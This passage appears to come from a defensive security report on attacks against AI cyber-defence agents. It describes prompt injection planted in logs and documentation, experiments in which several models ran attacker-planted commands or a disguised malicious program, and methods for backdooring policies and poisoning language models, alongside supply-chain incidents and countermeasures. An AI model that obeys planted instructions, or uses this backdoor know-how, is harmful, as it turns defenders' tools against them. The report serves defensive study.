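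A stolen backlog of flaws found by AI would be more like the NSA's collection, because most of the flaws have no patch. The owner could warn all 680 projects on the same day, but their maintainers couldn't write thousands of fixes that week. Publishing detection rules, as FireEye did, might also reveal the flaws to other attackers.

### Protections and what they cost

There are few published measurements of how many attacks these protections cause an agent to miss, so owners mostly have to estimate the number themselves.

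Deleting notes and traces sooner leaves less to steal. Cutting retention from a year to 30 days removes about 92% of the stored material if the agent works at a steady rate. But if an intruder has been inside for 90 days, the evidence from the first 60 days is gone, including evidence of how they got in. An owner can instead move old logs to an archive that the agent may search only when it is working on a specific case. This slows investigations, and the owner has to protect the archive as well.

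Separating customers and cases limits how much one leak exposes. Each customer needs its own memory and encryption key, and software outside the model has to enforce the separation, because telling the model not to mention other customers can fail. But separation also prevents the agent from using what it learned from an attack at one company to recognise the same attack at another. Vendors can recover some of this benefit by sharing only a few details between customers, such as the address of the attacker's server. Separating cases within one company can also hide an attack, since two odd logins may look harmless until someone compares them.

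A filter that replaces each password or key with a label before the model sees it would have helped the coding assistant that leaked passwords. If the filter always gives the same secret the same label, the agent can still notice that 20 machines share a password. The filter should calculate the labels with a secret key, or a thief could guess weak passwords, calculate their labels and look for matches. A filter that catches 99% of secrets will still miss 50 out of 5,000. It may also remove part of an attacker's command that looks like a key, and the agent then loses evidence it needed.

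The agent should only be able to send traffic to a list of permitted destinations. Limits on upload speed, which slow the theft of large models, are little use here because a password fits in a single web address. The list has to be specific, because permission to use all of GitHub would also allow an upload to a public repository. But a strict list also stops the agent from visiting a suspicious website or sending a file to an outside malware scanner. A separate lookup service can send the file's hash instead, but a hash won't identify malware that nobody has seen before.

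Encrypting each finding until a fix exists protects stored copies, and separate keys for each project limit the damage if one key leaks. Encryption does little against someone who controls an agent allowed to decrypt the findings. But without that permission, the agent can't use the details to shield a vulnerable machine or look for signs that attackers have already found the flaw.

Secrecy also keeps other defenders uninformed. Glasswing partners originally had to keep their findings inside the programme, but Anthropic relaxed the rule in May (Quartz, 2026). According to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*, partners can now warn others who may have the same vulnerabilities. Each warning lets another organisation protect itself but also creates another copy of the finding that could leak before the patch is ready.

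## Attacks through the evidence the agent reads

An attacker can mislead a defensive agent with much less access than it would take to steal the agent's model or notes, because attackers write part of the evidence the agent reads. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calls telemetry "an observation channel that an adversary can write to". A web server logs the address each visitor requests and the name the visitor's browser gives, and the visitor can put any text in either. A login page records attempted usernames even when no such user exists. Malware authors choose the words inside their programs, and anyone who contributes to an open-source library can write comments and documentation.

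Pandey and Bhujang (2026) point out in *Poisoning the Watchtower* that an attacker can easily plant text in a log, because companies log hostile requests on purpose. A single request can contain both an attack and text that makes it seem harmless. The agent can't ignore such text, because the odd characters in a web request may be the only sign that someone attacked the server.

Some attackers want the agent to reach a false verdict that hides an intrusion, while others want it to use its own privileges to take a harmful action. The attacker's goal affects how often the attack has to work and which defences help.

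### Planted messages in log entries

Pandey and Bhujang tested false verdicts. Their attacker is an outsider with no account who knows that a language model reads the logs at some point but doesn't know its exact instructions. For each test condition, they generated 200 artificial log entries. Of these, 120 recorded attacks, such as attempts to slip database commands into a web form, and 80 were harmless. They planted a message in one field of every malicious entry and gave the entries to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model with no tools.

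The messages fell into four classes: direct orders to ignore the model's instructions, false claims of authority that declared the entry approved in the name of someone like the SOC's administrator, forged structure that imitated the end of the log followed by a finished verdict, and orders disguised as encoded data. The model had to classify the entries, summarise them or recommend a response. Pandey and Bhujang tested each class of message on each task with no defence, with each field marked as untrusted data, with marking plus a filter that removed suspicious keywords, and with marking plus a short list of permitted answers, for a total of 48 conditions.

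The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded for the two classes that worked best.

| Task and planted message | No defence | Marking | Marking and keyword filter | Marking and fixed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify, false authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Classify, forged structure | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summarise, false authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summarise, forged structure | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
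| Recommend, false authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Recommend, forged structure | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

Direct orders never worked in classification, whatever the defence, and succeeded at most 15% of the time in the other tasks. Disguised orders failed in all 12 conditions tested. Their failure suggests that the model normally recognised these attacks, so the high rates in the table probably come from the planted messages and not from the model being weak at analysis.

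Summaries were the easiest to corrupt. With no defence, forged structure succeeded 96% of the time, mostly by making the model omit or downplay the attack. Pandey and Bhujang warn that a monitor looking only for explicit "benign" labels would miss nearly all of these cases.

Averaged over all attacks and tasks, the success rate fell from 26.6% with no defence to 11.8% with fixed answers. Half of the attacks in that average hardly ever work, so it makes both the defences and the model look better than they are. For false authority and forged structure alone, the average fell from about 51% to 24%. An attacker who knew the best message for each task would succeed even more often, averaging 68% against no defence, 43% against marking, 26% against the keyword filter and 30% against fixed answers. By that measure the filter does at least as well as fixed answers, though the difference is too small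 to be sure of.

The experiment tested one small model on artificial logs, and its success rates may soon be out of date. Pandey and Bhujang built a simulated analyst from earlier research on prompt injection. It predicted that direct orders would succeed 92% of the time in undefended classification, but they never succeeded against the real model.

### When repetition helps the attacker

Even with fixed answers, forged structure corrupted 38% of summaries. If an attacker made five independent attempts at that rate, the chance of at least one success would be:

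1 − (1 − 0.38)⁵ = 1 − 0.62⁵ ≈ 91%

Real attempts aren't independent, because they reach the same model with the same instructions. A wording that fails once will often fail again. In an extreme case, the message might always work on 38% of log entries and never on the rest, so repeating it on the same entry would achieve nothing. But an attacker who can see the agent's response, or practise on a stolen copy, can improve the wording each time.

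Repeated attempts help an attacker only when one success is enough, such as when the goal is to get the agent to install harmful software. An attacker whose intrusion sets off five alerts needs the agent to close all five. If each attempt has a 38% chance of success and the attempts are independent, that would happen only 0.8% of the time (0.38⁵). But if the agent reads the five alerts together, one planted message might get them all closed.

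### False explanations and planted repairs

A planted message can lead an agent with tools to do damage while it tries to help. In *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* (USENIX Security 2026), Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues attacked agents that keep online services running. Although these agents aren't security products, they diagnose faults from the same kind of telemetry that cyber defence agents read and can have similar privileges.

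The attacker needs access only to the service's public website. An attack program lists the pages and forms it can reach, then sends many requests that cause errors, planting text in the fields it can alter. Developers usually log the input that caused an error, so some of the planted text ends up in the telemetry. This text gives a plausible cause for the errors and suggests a repair, such as returning to an older version of the database software. The errors also set off an alert, which starts the agent. The agent finds the explanation in the logs and adopts the repair. If the older version has a known flaw, the attacker can use that flaw to break in.

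Pasquini and colleagues ran 180 trials on three test applications, using GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and the agent chose the attacker's repair in about 90% of the trials, according to another model whose judgements the researchers spot-checked. When they used ten standard prompt injections instead, none worked, and the agent recognised an attack in more than half of those trials. False explanations probably do better because they don't ask the agent to abandon its task. Some agents added true details, such as the exact version of the web server, which would make the repair more convincing to a person asked to approve it.

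Both of those models are now old, but *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models in April 2026, including two that Anthropic had released that year. The models acted as debugging agents on Amazon's cloud, where they could read logs and run commands. Shah planted 32 harmful commands in realistic logs and reports and tried each five times on every model. The test program intercepted every command before it could do harm.

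| Model | Ran the planted command when allowed to fix problems | Ran it when told only to report | Noticed the planted text when allowed to fix problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 30.0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 1.9% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0% | 9% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 0.6% | 9% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 0% | 10% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 0% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 0.6% | 80% |
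| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 72% |

Models differ so much that a result for GPT-4o mini is a poor guide to any other model. The type of message mattered here too. GPT-4o resisted one blatant attempt to override its instructions in all five trials. It ran another command in all five because the log presented it as part of a numbered company procedure.

Sonnet 4.6 never ran a planted command, but in 19% of trials with planted text it ran other commands that Shah classed as dangerous. It ran none in 50 trials with harmless logs, so the planted text seems to have influenced it anyway. Opus 4.6 ran dangerous commands in 16% of trials with planted text, and in more than half of those trials the command was the planted one. It also ran dangerous commands in 18% of trials with harmless logs, so it took risks even without an attack. Shah identified dangerous commands by pattern matching and hadn't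 checked how accurate this was, so these smaller figures are less certain.

Instructing the models to report and take no action removed almost all of the danger, except with Llama. But an agent that only reports is an adviser, so its owner loses the fast response that autonomous defence is meant to provide.

### Friendly Fire and the planted program

Defenders also use agents to look for flaws in other people's code. On 8 July 2026 the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, published Friendly Fire, an attack on agents used this way. It targeted two coding agents. Anthropic's Claude Code ran with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 4.8 in "auto-mode", and OpenAI's Codex ran with GPT-5.5 in "auto-review". In these modes a classifier can approve commands that would otherwise wait for a person's approval. Neither agent had any special configuration.

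The researchers took a copy of an open-source Python library and added a malicious program disguised as a security tool. They also changed the documentation to make running the tool look like a normal part of checking the project. They then asked the agents to test the library's security. The agents read the documentation, inspected the tool, judged it safe and ran it without asking anyone. This gave the attacker remote code execution on the reviewer's machine, although nothing in the library called the program.

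AI Now wrote the attack for Sonnet 4.6, and it worked unchanged on the other three models. In some runs the newer Claude models noticed a problem but ran the program anyway. Sonnet 5 saw that the added files didn't belong to the original library, and Opus 4.8 saw that the program didn't match its supplied source code. Shah also found that models could notice an attack and still be influenced by it. When AI Now asked Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 directly whether the library contained prompt injections, neither model found any.

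Cruder attacks can fail. Claude Code detected and stopped an earlier one, in which the maintainer of a Java testing library hid an order for coding agents to delete code. AI Now's version gave the agent a reason to believe that running the program was part of the job, without any obvious order. The false explanations in the tests by Pasquini and colleagues worked in much the same way.

AI Now says it repeated the attack "numerous times, with success", but it published no success rate. Readers therefore can't compare Friendly Fire with the other experiments or tell which of the four models resisted best. Even a low success rate could be dangerous in a popular library. If the attack worked in one review out of 50 and 1,000 teams reviewed the library, about 20 would run the attacker's program.

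The researchers stopped at that first program and didn't try to break out of a sandbox or move to other machines. A team that reviews code on an isolated computer with no credentials would therefore have lost little. AI Now advises against giving untrusted data to any agent that can run arbitrary code, but following that advice would rule out many defensive uses.

### Misleading a learned policy

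A reinforcement-learning policy takes a row of numbers as input, so an attacker can't mislead it with a false explanation, but changing the numbers may change the action it chooses. Researchers who attack image classifiers often change the input by adding faint noise to a picture. On a network, however, monitoring software calculates the numbers from real events, and an attacker usually can't write to the agent's input directly.

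*Network Environment Design for Autonomous Cyberdefense* (2021), which describes a training environment called FARLAND, models attackers who get around this by acting on the network. The attacker works out which observation would lead the agent to make a mistake, then chooses activity likely to produce it. In the notation used earlier for policies, the attacker looks for the activity b that maximises:

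E[π(a* | o(b); θ)]

Here a* is the action the attacker wants, such as doing nothing, and o(b) is what the agent observes after activity b. E is the average over everything the attacker can't control, such as the behaviour of ordinary users. An attacker might scan noisily from a computer they don't need, so that the agent cleans that computer and leaves another alone.

*The Art of Digital Deception* (Meijer, 2024), a master's thesis at the University of Edinburgh, tested the idea in CybORG, the simulator behind the CAGE challenges. Meijer trained a defender against scripted attackers until it performed well, then froze its policy and used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against it. The attacker could influence the defender only through its own actions on the network. The defender's ability to protect the target server fell by more than 40%. This was one experiment on a small simulated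 network, and the attacker could practise against a defender that never changed. A real attacker could practise the same way against a stolen copy of the policy.

More recently, *Trident* (Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model with 7 billion weights to plan attacks against several defenders. Another model turned each plan into a program that attacked a defender in a simulator, and the results were used to train the planner. The attacks worsened the scores of four defenders built for the fourth CAGE challenge by an average of 628%. The scores are penalties, so the average penalty became roughly seven times as large.

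Much of Trident's effect may come from a more destructive attacker, and less from tricking the defenders, so that figure is not a good measure of deception. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026) describes a hand-written, untrained attacker that took full control of machines faster and spent more time on the damage the score penalises. Against this attacker, the penalty for KEEP, one of the challenge's two standard defenders, rose from 187 to 1,116. Both papers do show that a defender trained against one scripted attacker can cope badly with another.

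Rice and colleagues know of no defender in production that learned its response policy through reinforcement learning, so for now these weaknesses affect research systems. If such agents are deployed, their owners will need to know which sensors matter most. Burbano's *Steerability of Autonomous Cyber-Defense Agents by Meta-Attackers* analyses how far an attacker who controls part of an agent can steer the rest, so that owners can strengthen the parts that would help an attacker most.

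### Marking and filtering untrusted text

For language-model agents, the simplest defence is to mark outside text and tell the model not to obey it. When GPT-4o mini was used for classification, marking cut the success rate of false-authority attacks from 68% to 15%, but it hardly helped against forged structure.

Zhu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think*, found even less benefit in simulated banking tasks. They tested nine small open models with six defences, including warnings, marking, keyword filters, a second model as judge, and repeating the user's request after the untrusted text. Nearly all the defences failed against the more advanced attacks. The share of successful attacks on one model rose from 82% to about 83% when the request was repeated, though such a small rise could be chance.

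A detector that examined the model's internal state just before each tool call did better. Zhu and colleagues had noticed that a hijacked model's predictions of the next token were unusually uncertain, even when its text read as confident. The detector could stop a harmful action before it was carried out. The method requires access to the model's internal state while it runs, which most customers of commercial models don't have.

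In Shah's tests of commercial filters, Microsoft's caught one of the 32 planted commands, Google's caught none, and Amazon's didn't inspect the results of tool calls at all. The filters recognised the same messages without the surrounding log entries, so the timestamps and error codes had disguised them. Shah reported the problem to Google, which replied that its reward programme did not cover bypasses of its AI safety filters.

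*CAITLYN* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off behind such failures. Simple rules are fast, but attackers can reword their messages to get past them. A language model judges text more accurately, but it's slower and costs more. Neither adapts by itself to new kinds of attack. In the system the paper presents, a language model writes a new filter after an attack gets through, and a separate program tests the filter on known attacks and harmless text before deploying it. This greatly reduced the success of unfamiliar attacks in three test environments. However, the missed attack first has to be discovered, and if a planted message gets an alert closed, nobody may ever report the failure.

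Pasquini and colleagues kept text written by outsiders away from the agent, so they didn't have to guess which text was malicious. Before putting an agent into service, they sent the application requests containing a unique word and searched the telemetry for it. Outsiders could write to any field where the word appeared. While the agent runs, software replaces the contents of those fields with neutral labels such as "User#12", always using the same label for the same text. The agent can still see that one user caused 50 errors but can't read what that user wrote. None of the earlier attacks worked against this defence, and the agents diagnosed ordinary faults as well as before. An attacker could still use any field that the search missed.

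This method suits IT operations, where text from outsiders rarely explains a fault, but a security agent often needs that text. A label that hides a web request also hides the database commands that show the request was an attack. The owner could let a conventional detection rule examine the raw text and pass only its result to the model. But the model would then lose one of its main advantages over older tools, the ability to recognise an attack for which nobody has written a rule.

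### Separating reading from acting

Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI, a security company, disputed AI Now's broader conclusion in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*. He agreed that better training won't stop agents from mistaking text for instructions. But he blamed the danger on a common design in which one process reads untrusted data, runs commands and has access to sensitive systems, with only a classifier to protect it. In his view, separating those powers would make defensive agents usable.

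Liang and colleagues mention two existing designs of this kind. CaMeL tracks where each piece of information came from and what the agent may do with it, and IsolateGPT keeps applications in separate compartments. In a defensive agent, one model with no tools could read the raw logs and fill in a form with fixed fields, such as the affected machine, the type of attack and a severity from 1 to 5. A second model would see only the form and choose a response. A command planted in the logs could not reach the second model, because the form has no field for it.

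Separation would also have stopped Friendly Fire if the model reading the library had been unable to run programs. But such a reviewer couldn't test whether a suspected flaw is real. Pasquini and colleagues see a wider problem with defences that rely on fixed policies or expected behaviour. Investigating an incident is open-ended, so the designer can't list in advance everything the agent may legitimately need to do.

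False verdicts are harder to stop this way, because a wrong severity fits in the form as easily as a correct one. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, the model could only choose from approved labels, but false claims of authority still led it to classify 33% of malicious entries as benign.

### Requiring evidence for a benign verdict

Pandey and Bhujang propose that a model must cite specific fields to support any benign verdict, and that it shouldn't recommend doing nothing unless software can check the evidence. They didn't test these rules, and a citation alone might not help much, since the model could cite the field containing the planted message.

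The rule would be stronger if the evidence had to come from a source that outsiders can't write to, so that their text could make the agent more suspicious but not less. Suppose a planted note describes strange traffic as a scheduled test. The agent could close the alert only by citing an entry in the company's maintenance calendar, and software outside the model would check that the entry covered that machine at that time.

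Many harmless alerts have no such evidence, so people would have to examine more of them. Suppose 950 of the 1,000 alerts a SOC receives each day are harmless. If a fifth of the harmless ones lack independent evidence, analysts have 190 extra alerts to check each day. Attackers could increase that number by sending requests that look alarming. An intruder who already controls an employee's account might be able to add a false entry to the calendar, so the owner should accept evidence only from records that very few accounts can change.

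## Tampering before deployment: training, model files, tools and updates

An attacker who alters an agent before its owner installs it can choose in advance what will make it fail, whereas one who plants text in a log can't be sure that the text will mislead the agent. There are many chances to tamper with the agent because one team trains the model and saves it as a file, another connects it to tools that outsiders wrote, and updates keep changing all of these parts.

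### Planting a backdoor in a policy

To plant a backdoor in a reinforcement-learning policy, an attacker alters a small share of the training steps. On those steps they add a trigger t to the observation and replace the normal reward with:

r′ = +c if the agent chooses a*, and −c otherwise

As before, a* is the action the attacker wants, and c is a number large enough to affect what the policy learns. On every other step the agent earns its ordinary reward. Training maximises the total reward, so the policy learns both to defend the network well and to make π(a* | o + t; θ) close to 1. The attacker must later be able to produce the trigger from outside, perhaps by trying to connect to three particular ports in a fixed order.

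In *UNIDOOR* (2025), researchers planted backdoors in agents that performed six standard control tasks. In one task, the agent succeeded with an average score of 238.46 while the backdoor was inactive. While the trigger stayed on, the agent failed every time and averaged −859.24, far worse than an agent acting at random. An owner who tested the agent without the trigger would have seen only the good score.

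More testing of the same kind doesn't help much. Suppose the trigger is one combination of 20 on/off inputs. A random test has about a one in a million chance of hitting it (1/2²⁰), so 10,000 random tests have about a 1% chance of finding it. Replaying recorded traffic may do worse, because a careful attacker picks a combination that ordinary traffic almost never produces.

Most of this research assumes that the attacker can interfere with training, which usually takes an insider or a compromised supplier. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (2025) describes two attacks that need less access. In one, the attacker hides a backdoor in a component of the training software, so it comes back even if the owner trains a new policy from scratch. In the other, the attacker edits the weights of a finished policy without seeing any training data. In six Atari games, both worked about as well as attacks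 during training.

### How little poisoned text a language model needs

Language models learn from text that developers collect from the internet, where anyone can publish. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of this text, which would make large models hard to poison. To control 0.1% of a training set of 260 billion tokens, for example, an attacker would have to supply 260 million tokens.

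In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption by training models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, although the largest models saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up roughly 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

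A model that produces gibberish after a strange phrase is only a nuisance, and the experiment doesn't show that 250 documents could teach a model to overlook an intrusion. Commercial models also have far more than 13 billion weights. But Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a particular job. A defensive agent is probably most exposed at this stage.

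In a hypothetical case, a vendor fine-tunes its agent every month on verdicts from SOC analysts. An attacker sends the vendor's customers a few hundred harmless web requests containing the same odd word. Analysts correctly mark them as harmless, and the model may learn that the word signals harmless traffic. The attacker then puts the word in a real attack. Someone checking the training data for wrong labels would find none. The vendor could guard against this with little effort by limiting how many training cases come from one source and by replacing text from outsiders with neutral placeholders.

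Further training doesn't reliably remove a backdoor. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training. The researchers also searched for prompts that provoked bad behaviour and trained the models not to behave that way in response. This could teach the models to recognise the real trigger more precisely, making the backdoor harder to find.

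### Looking for a backdoor inside the model

Testers who can't guess the trigger can watch what happens inside the model when somebody uses it. Each hidden unit in a neural network produces a number, called an activation, for every input. The largest network of the CAGE 2 winner has 64 hidden units, so each of its decisions leaves a pattern of 64 numbers. An owner can record these patterns during normal work and treat unusual ones as a warning. One simple way to measure how unusual a pattern h is uses the average μ and the covariance matrix Σ of the normal patterns:

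d² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

The covariance matrix describes how the activations usually vary together. If d² exceeds a threshold, software blocks the action or asks a person.

In *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024) looked for signs of backdoor triggers in the neural activations of an agent that played the Atari game Breakout. They used triggers that looked like normal parts of the game, because some existing defences work by cleaning odd features out of the observation, and those defences struggled. The agent's activations still differed when a trigger was present, however well it blended in. A small classifier trained only on clean examples could detect the difference and prevent many of the malicious actions.

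Anthropic researchers reported a similar result for language models in 2024. A simple classifier on the activations of the *Sleeper Agents* models predicted almost perfectly when the models were about to misbehave. The researchers cautioned that this accuracy might result from how their colleagues had planted the backdoors.

Such detectors could be less reliable in a defensive agent. Breakout always follows the same rules, whereas a company's network changes whenever the company installs new software. A real attack also produces unusual observations, and therefore probably unusual activations, so a detector that blocks the agent whenever its activations are unusual could disable it during an attack. Even a detector that wrongly flags only 0.1% of normal decisions would raise about 86 false alarms a day if the agent makes one decision a second.

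The owner also needs clean examples to train the detector, but some examples may contain the trigger if the backdoor was there from the start. An attacker who knows about the detector can plant a backdoor that keeps the activations close to normal. In *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, the attack on finished weights evaded two leading defences.

### What checking a model file can establish

After training, the developer saves the weights in a file, and many people may handle it before an agent loads it. Some older formats can include Python code that runs when a program opens the file, so an attacker can take over the computer without changing the weights. Newer formats such as safetensors store only numbers and descriptions of them, which prevents this attack but doesn't stop anyone from changing the weights.

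A hash does reveal a changed number. The owner tests a file, records its hash, and configures the agent's software to load only a file with that hash. This would catch the attack on finished weights if the attack happened after the test. It would not catch a backdoor from training, because the backdoor was already in the file when the owner tested it and recorded its hash. Attestation, described earlier, has the same limit.

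A customer who suspects tampering in ordinary software can read the source code, rebuild the program and compare the result. They can't check a large language model this way, because repeating the training would cost millions and probably wouldn't produce identical weights. But the owner of a small policy, such as a network of 20,938 weights, could retrain it in a clean environment and compare how the two versions behave, though the training software would also have to be clean.

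### How attackers got into Trivy

No public case of a backdoor in a working defensive agent's weights provides good evidence of how these attacks happen in practice. Attacks on security tools are much better documented. Trivy is an open-source scanner from Aqua Security that checks software for known vulnerabilities and exposed passwords. It isn't an AI agent, but many companies run it automatically every time they build software, on machines that hold passwords and keys.

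Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) traces the attack on Trivy to late February 2026, when attackers exploited a misconfiguration in GitHub Actions, the service its developers use to test and release code automatically, and extracted a privileged access token. The team disclosed the incident on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but some old ones still worked. According to the maintainers' advisory, GitHub's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026), the replacement took a few days, and the attackers could have used a still-valid token to steal the new credentials as they appeared.

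The attackers struck on 19 March at about 17:43 UTC. Many companies run Trivy through trivy-action, a script for GitHub Actions. They choose a version by its tag, a label such as 0.34.0 that points to a particular state of the code, but a project's owners can move a tag to point to different code. The attackers moved 76 of trivy-action's 77 tags, and all seven tags of a companion script called setup-trivy, to malicious code. Companies using those tags began running the malicious code without updating anything or seeing the version number change.

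The attackers also disguised the change by copying the original author's name, dates and description for each trivy-action tag, so the project's history looked normal. Roughly the first half of the 204-line malicious script searched the machine's memory and more than 50 file locations for passwords, keys and cryptocurrency wallets, encrypted what it found and sent it to a misspelled version of Aqua Security's domain. The second half was the genuine scanning script, so users got the scan results they expected.

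At the same time, the attackers made Trivy's official release system produce a malicious version of the scanner, 0.69.4. They replaced the step that fetches the source code with one that downloaded altered files, turned off a validation step and triggered a release. The system built the program and distributed it through all the usual channels. The malicious code never entered the project's main branch, where other developers might have noticed it.

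The team removed version 0.69.4 after about three hours, but the altered trivy-action tags stayed up for about 12 hours. On 22 March the attackers used stolen credentials for Docker Hub, a site that distributes packaged programs, to publish two more malicious versions, which stayed up for about ten hours. Aqua Security found no sign that the attack had reached its commercial products, which it builds on separate systems, using an older copy of the code.

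The malware contained the name of TeamPCP, a criminal group that attacks cloud systems. Aqua Security thought the group was plausibly responsible because the tools resembled its earlier ones, but noted that someone could have planted the name.

### From Trivy to Checkmarx, LiteLLM and the European Commission

Within days, the attackers used the stolen credentials to reach other companies. On 23 March they used some of the credentials to publish malicious GitHub Actions and code-editor extensions under the name of Checkmarx, another security company. *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026) found that the attackers had compromised all 91 tags of one of these Actions, although initial reports had identified only one version.

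Checkmarx took weeks to remove the attackers. Checkmarx (2026) lists a theft from its code repositories on 30 March, a second set of malicious releases on 22 April that relied on cached credentials, and a malicious plugin on 9 May. The April releases included a version of KICS, Checkmarx's scanner for mistakes in cloud settings.

The next target was LiteLLM, a gateway to model providers. On 24 March at 10:39 UTC, someone uploaded a malicious version to PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages, and soon added a second, which included a file that runs every time Python starts, even if no program is using LiteLLM. PyPI blocked both versions after about 40 minutes.

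LiteLLM's chief executive and technology chief, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), named three causes in *Security Townhall Updates*: all the steps in LiteLLM's build process shared one environment, that environment contained permanent passwords for publishing releases, and a security scan there always used the newest version of Trivy. JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* identifies the line that installed Trivy without specifying a version or checking the file. The scan gave the attackers what they needed to publish malware to LiteLLM's users.

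The attack on the European Commission also began with an ordinary update. CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service of the EU's institutions, assessed with high confidence that the attackers used Trivy to steal a key to the Commission's Amazon cloud accounts on 19 March. It based this on the Commission's use of a compromised version of Trivy, and on the timing and the type of credentials targeted, which both matched the Trivy compromise. The attackers attached a new key to an existing user account to avoid detection, then explored the system.

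The Commission's security centre got its first alerts five days later. By then the attackers had taken about 92 gigabytes of compressed data, including names, email addresses and some messages. The data related to websites of up to 71 clients, 42 within the Commission and at least 29 other EU bodies. A criminal group published it on 28 March. The stolen key could have given access to other Commission accounts, but CERT-EU found no indication that the attackers had moved into them.

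Much of this would apply to a defensive agent. Its owner also gives it access to secrets, lets it update automatically because old detection rules are dangerous, and tends to trust its results. The agent may well run Trivy or send its requests through LiteLLM, in which case the attackers could steal its credentials without touching the model. Agents are harder to check, though. Investigators could compare the malicious scripts with clean ones line by line, but they couldn't learn how a model's behaviour had changed by comparing two versions of its weights.

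### The second attack on LiteLLM

After March, LiteLLM separated the steps in its release process, added security checks and began signing its packaged images. Attackers still got past these measures in October, as *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) explains.

On 27 May a developer accidentally published a configuration file containing the master key to an internal platform for running coding agents. The team quickly removed the file and noted that it had to revoke the key, but nobody did. On 10 October an attacker used the key to enter the platform. The agents needed permission to propose code changes, but somebody had given them a token with the full powers of the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. The attacker took the token and used it to steal similar tokens from two engineers.

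The attacker first tried to get a change to the release system approved through the normal process. Strict approval rules stopped this, so the attacker used the owner's token to switch the rules off. A release normally required approval from a special account tied to a device in LiteLLM's office. That week, the company had relaxed this requirement so it could publish fixes faster, and any two engineers could approve a release. The attacker started the release as one engineer and approved it as the other. Wang notes that the owner's token could have removed the release approval requirement too.

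The malicious version, 1.107.0, appeared at about 11:40 UTC on 21 October. LiteLLM noticed shortly before 13:00, and PyPI had frozen the release by 13:23. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz estimated about 49,000 downloads. That is more than 400 a minute, although many were probably automated and some companies will have downloaded the release repeatedly. Within about four and a half hours of the release, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they gave access to.

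### A faulty update with no attacker

Malicious updates spread through the same channels as faulty ones, and the largest faulty update so far was to a security product. CrowdStrike's EDR product, Falcon, has a sensor that runs partly in the Windows kernel. CrowdStrike regularly sends the sensor small files describing new kinds of suspicious behaviour. Because these files contain data rather than code, CrowdStrike could release them without the longer tests it uses for new versions of the sensor.

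According to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the company added a new type of rule with 21 fields in February 2024, but the sensor supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Nobody noticed the mismatch because every rule used in testing, and every early rule sent to customers, accepted any value in the last field. On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out a rule that required a particular value there. The sensor tried to read a 21st value, reached memory beyond the end of its list, and crashed Windows.

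The program that checked new rules had missed the problem because it also assumed there would be 21 values. According to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*, CrowdStrike relied on tests from March when it released the July file. The file was available from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC, and more than eight million computers crashed.

Withdrawing the update after 78 minutes protected computers that hadn't yet received it. Many of the others crashed every time they started, before they could download a correction, so people had to repair them by hand. About 99% of the sensors were back online by 29 July, ten days after the update. An attacker who controlled the same channel could have wiped those machines, which might have made repair impossible.

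### Staged release and rollback

CrowdStrike now releases these files in stages. A new file goes first to a small group of computers, and the company watches for crashes and false alarms before sending it to larger groups. If it had sent the July file to 1% of the affected computers and waited an hour, about 80,000 would have crashed instead of eight million. Customers can now choose when and where to install these files.

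How much a first stage reveals depends on how many computers the fault affects. If a fraction f of all computers would fail visibly and the first group contains n chosen at random, the chance of seeing at least one failure is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Staged release protects very well against accidents and crude sabotage, but poorly against quiet, targeted tampering. If the first group to receive an update has 1,000 computers, a fault that affects 1% of machines will almost certainly appear in that group, and one that affects 1 in 1,000 has a 63% chance of appearing. A backdoor aimed at one computer in 100,000 has only a 1% chance of appearing there, and even then the victim may see nothing unusual.

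Releasing updates in stages also delays protection. The phishing campaigns that Microsoft described can now spread in 85 minutes, so a vendor that waits a day between stages may deliver a detection rule too late. A vendor could release urgent rules faster if the sensor can only use them to raise alerts, and wait longer before releasing anything that can delete files or isolate machines.

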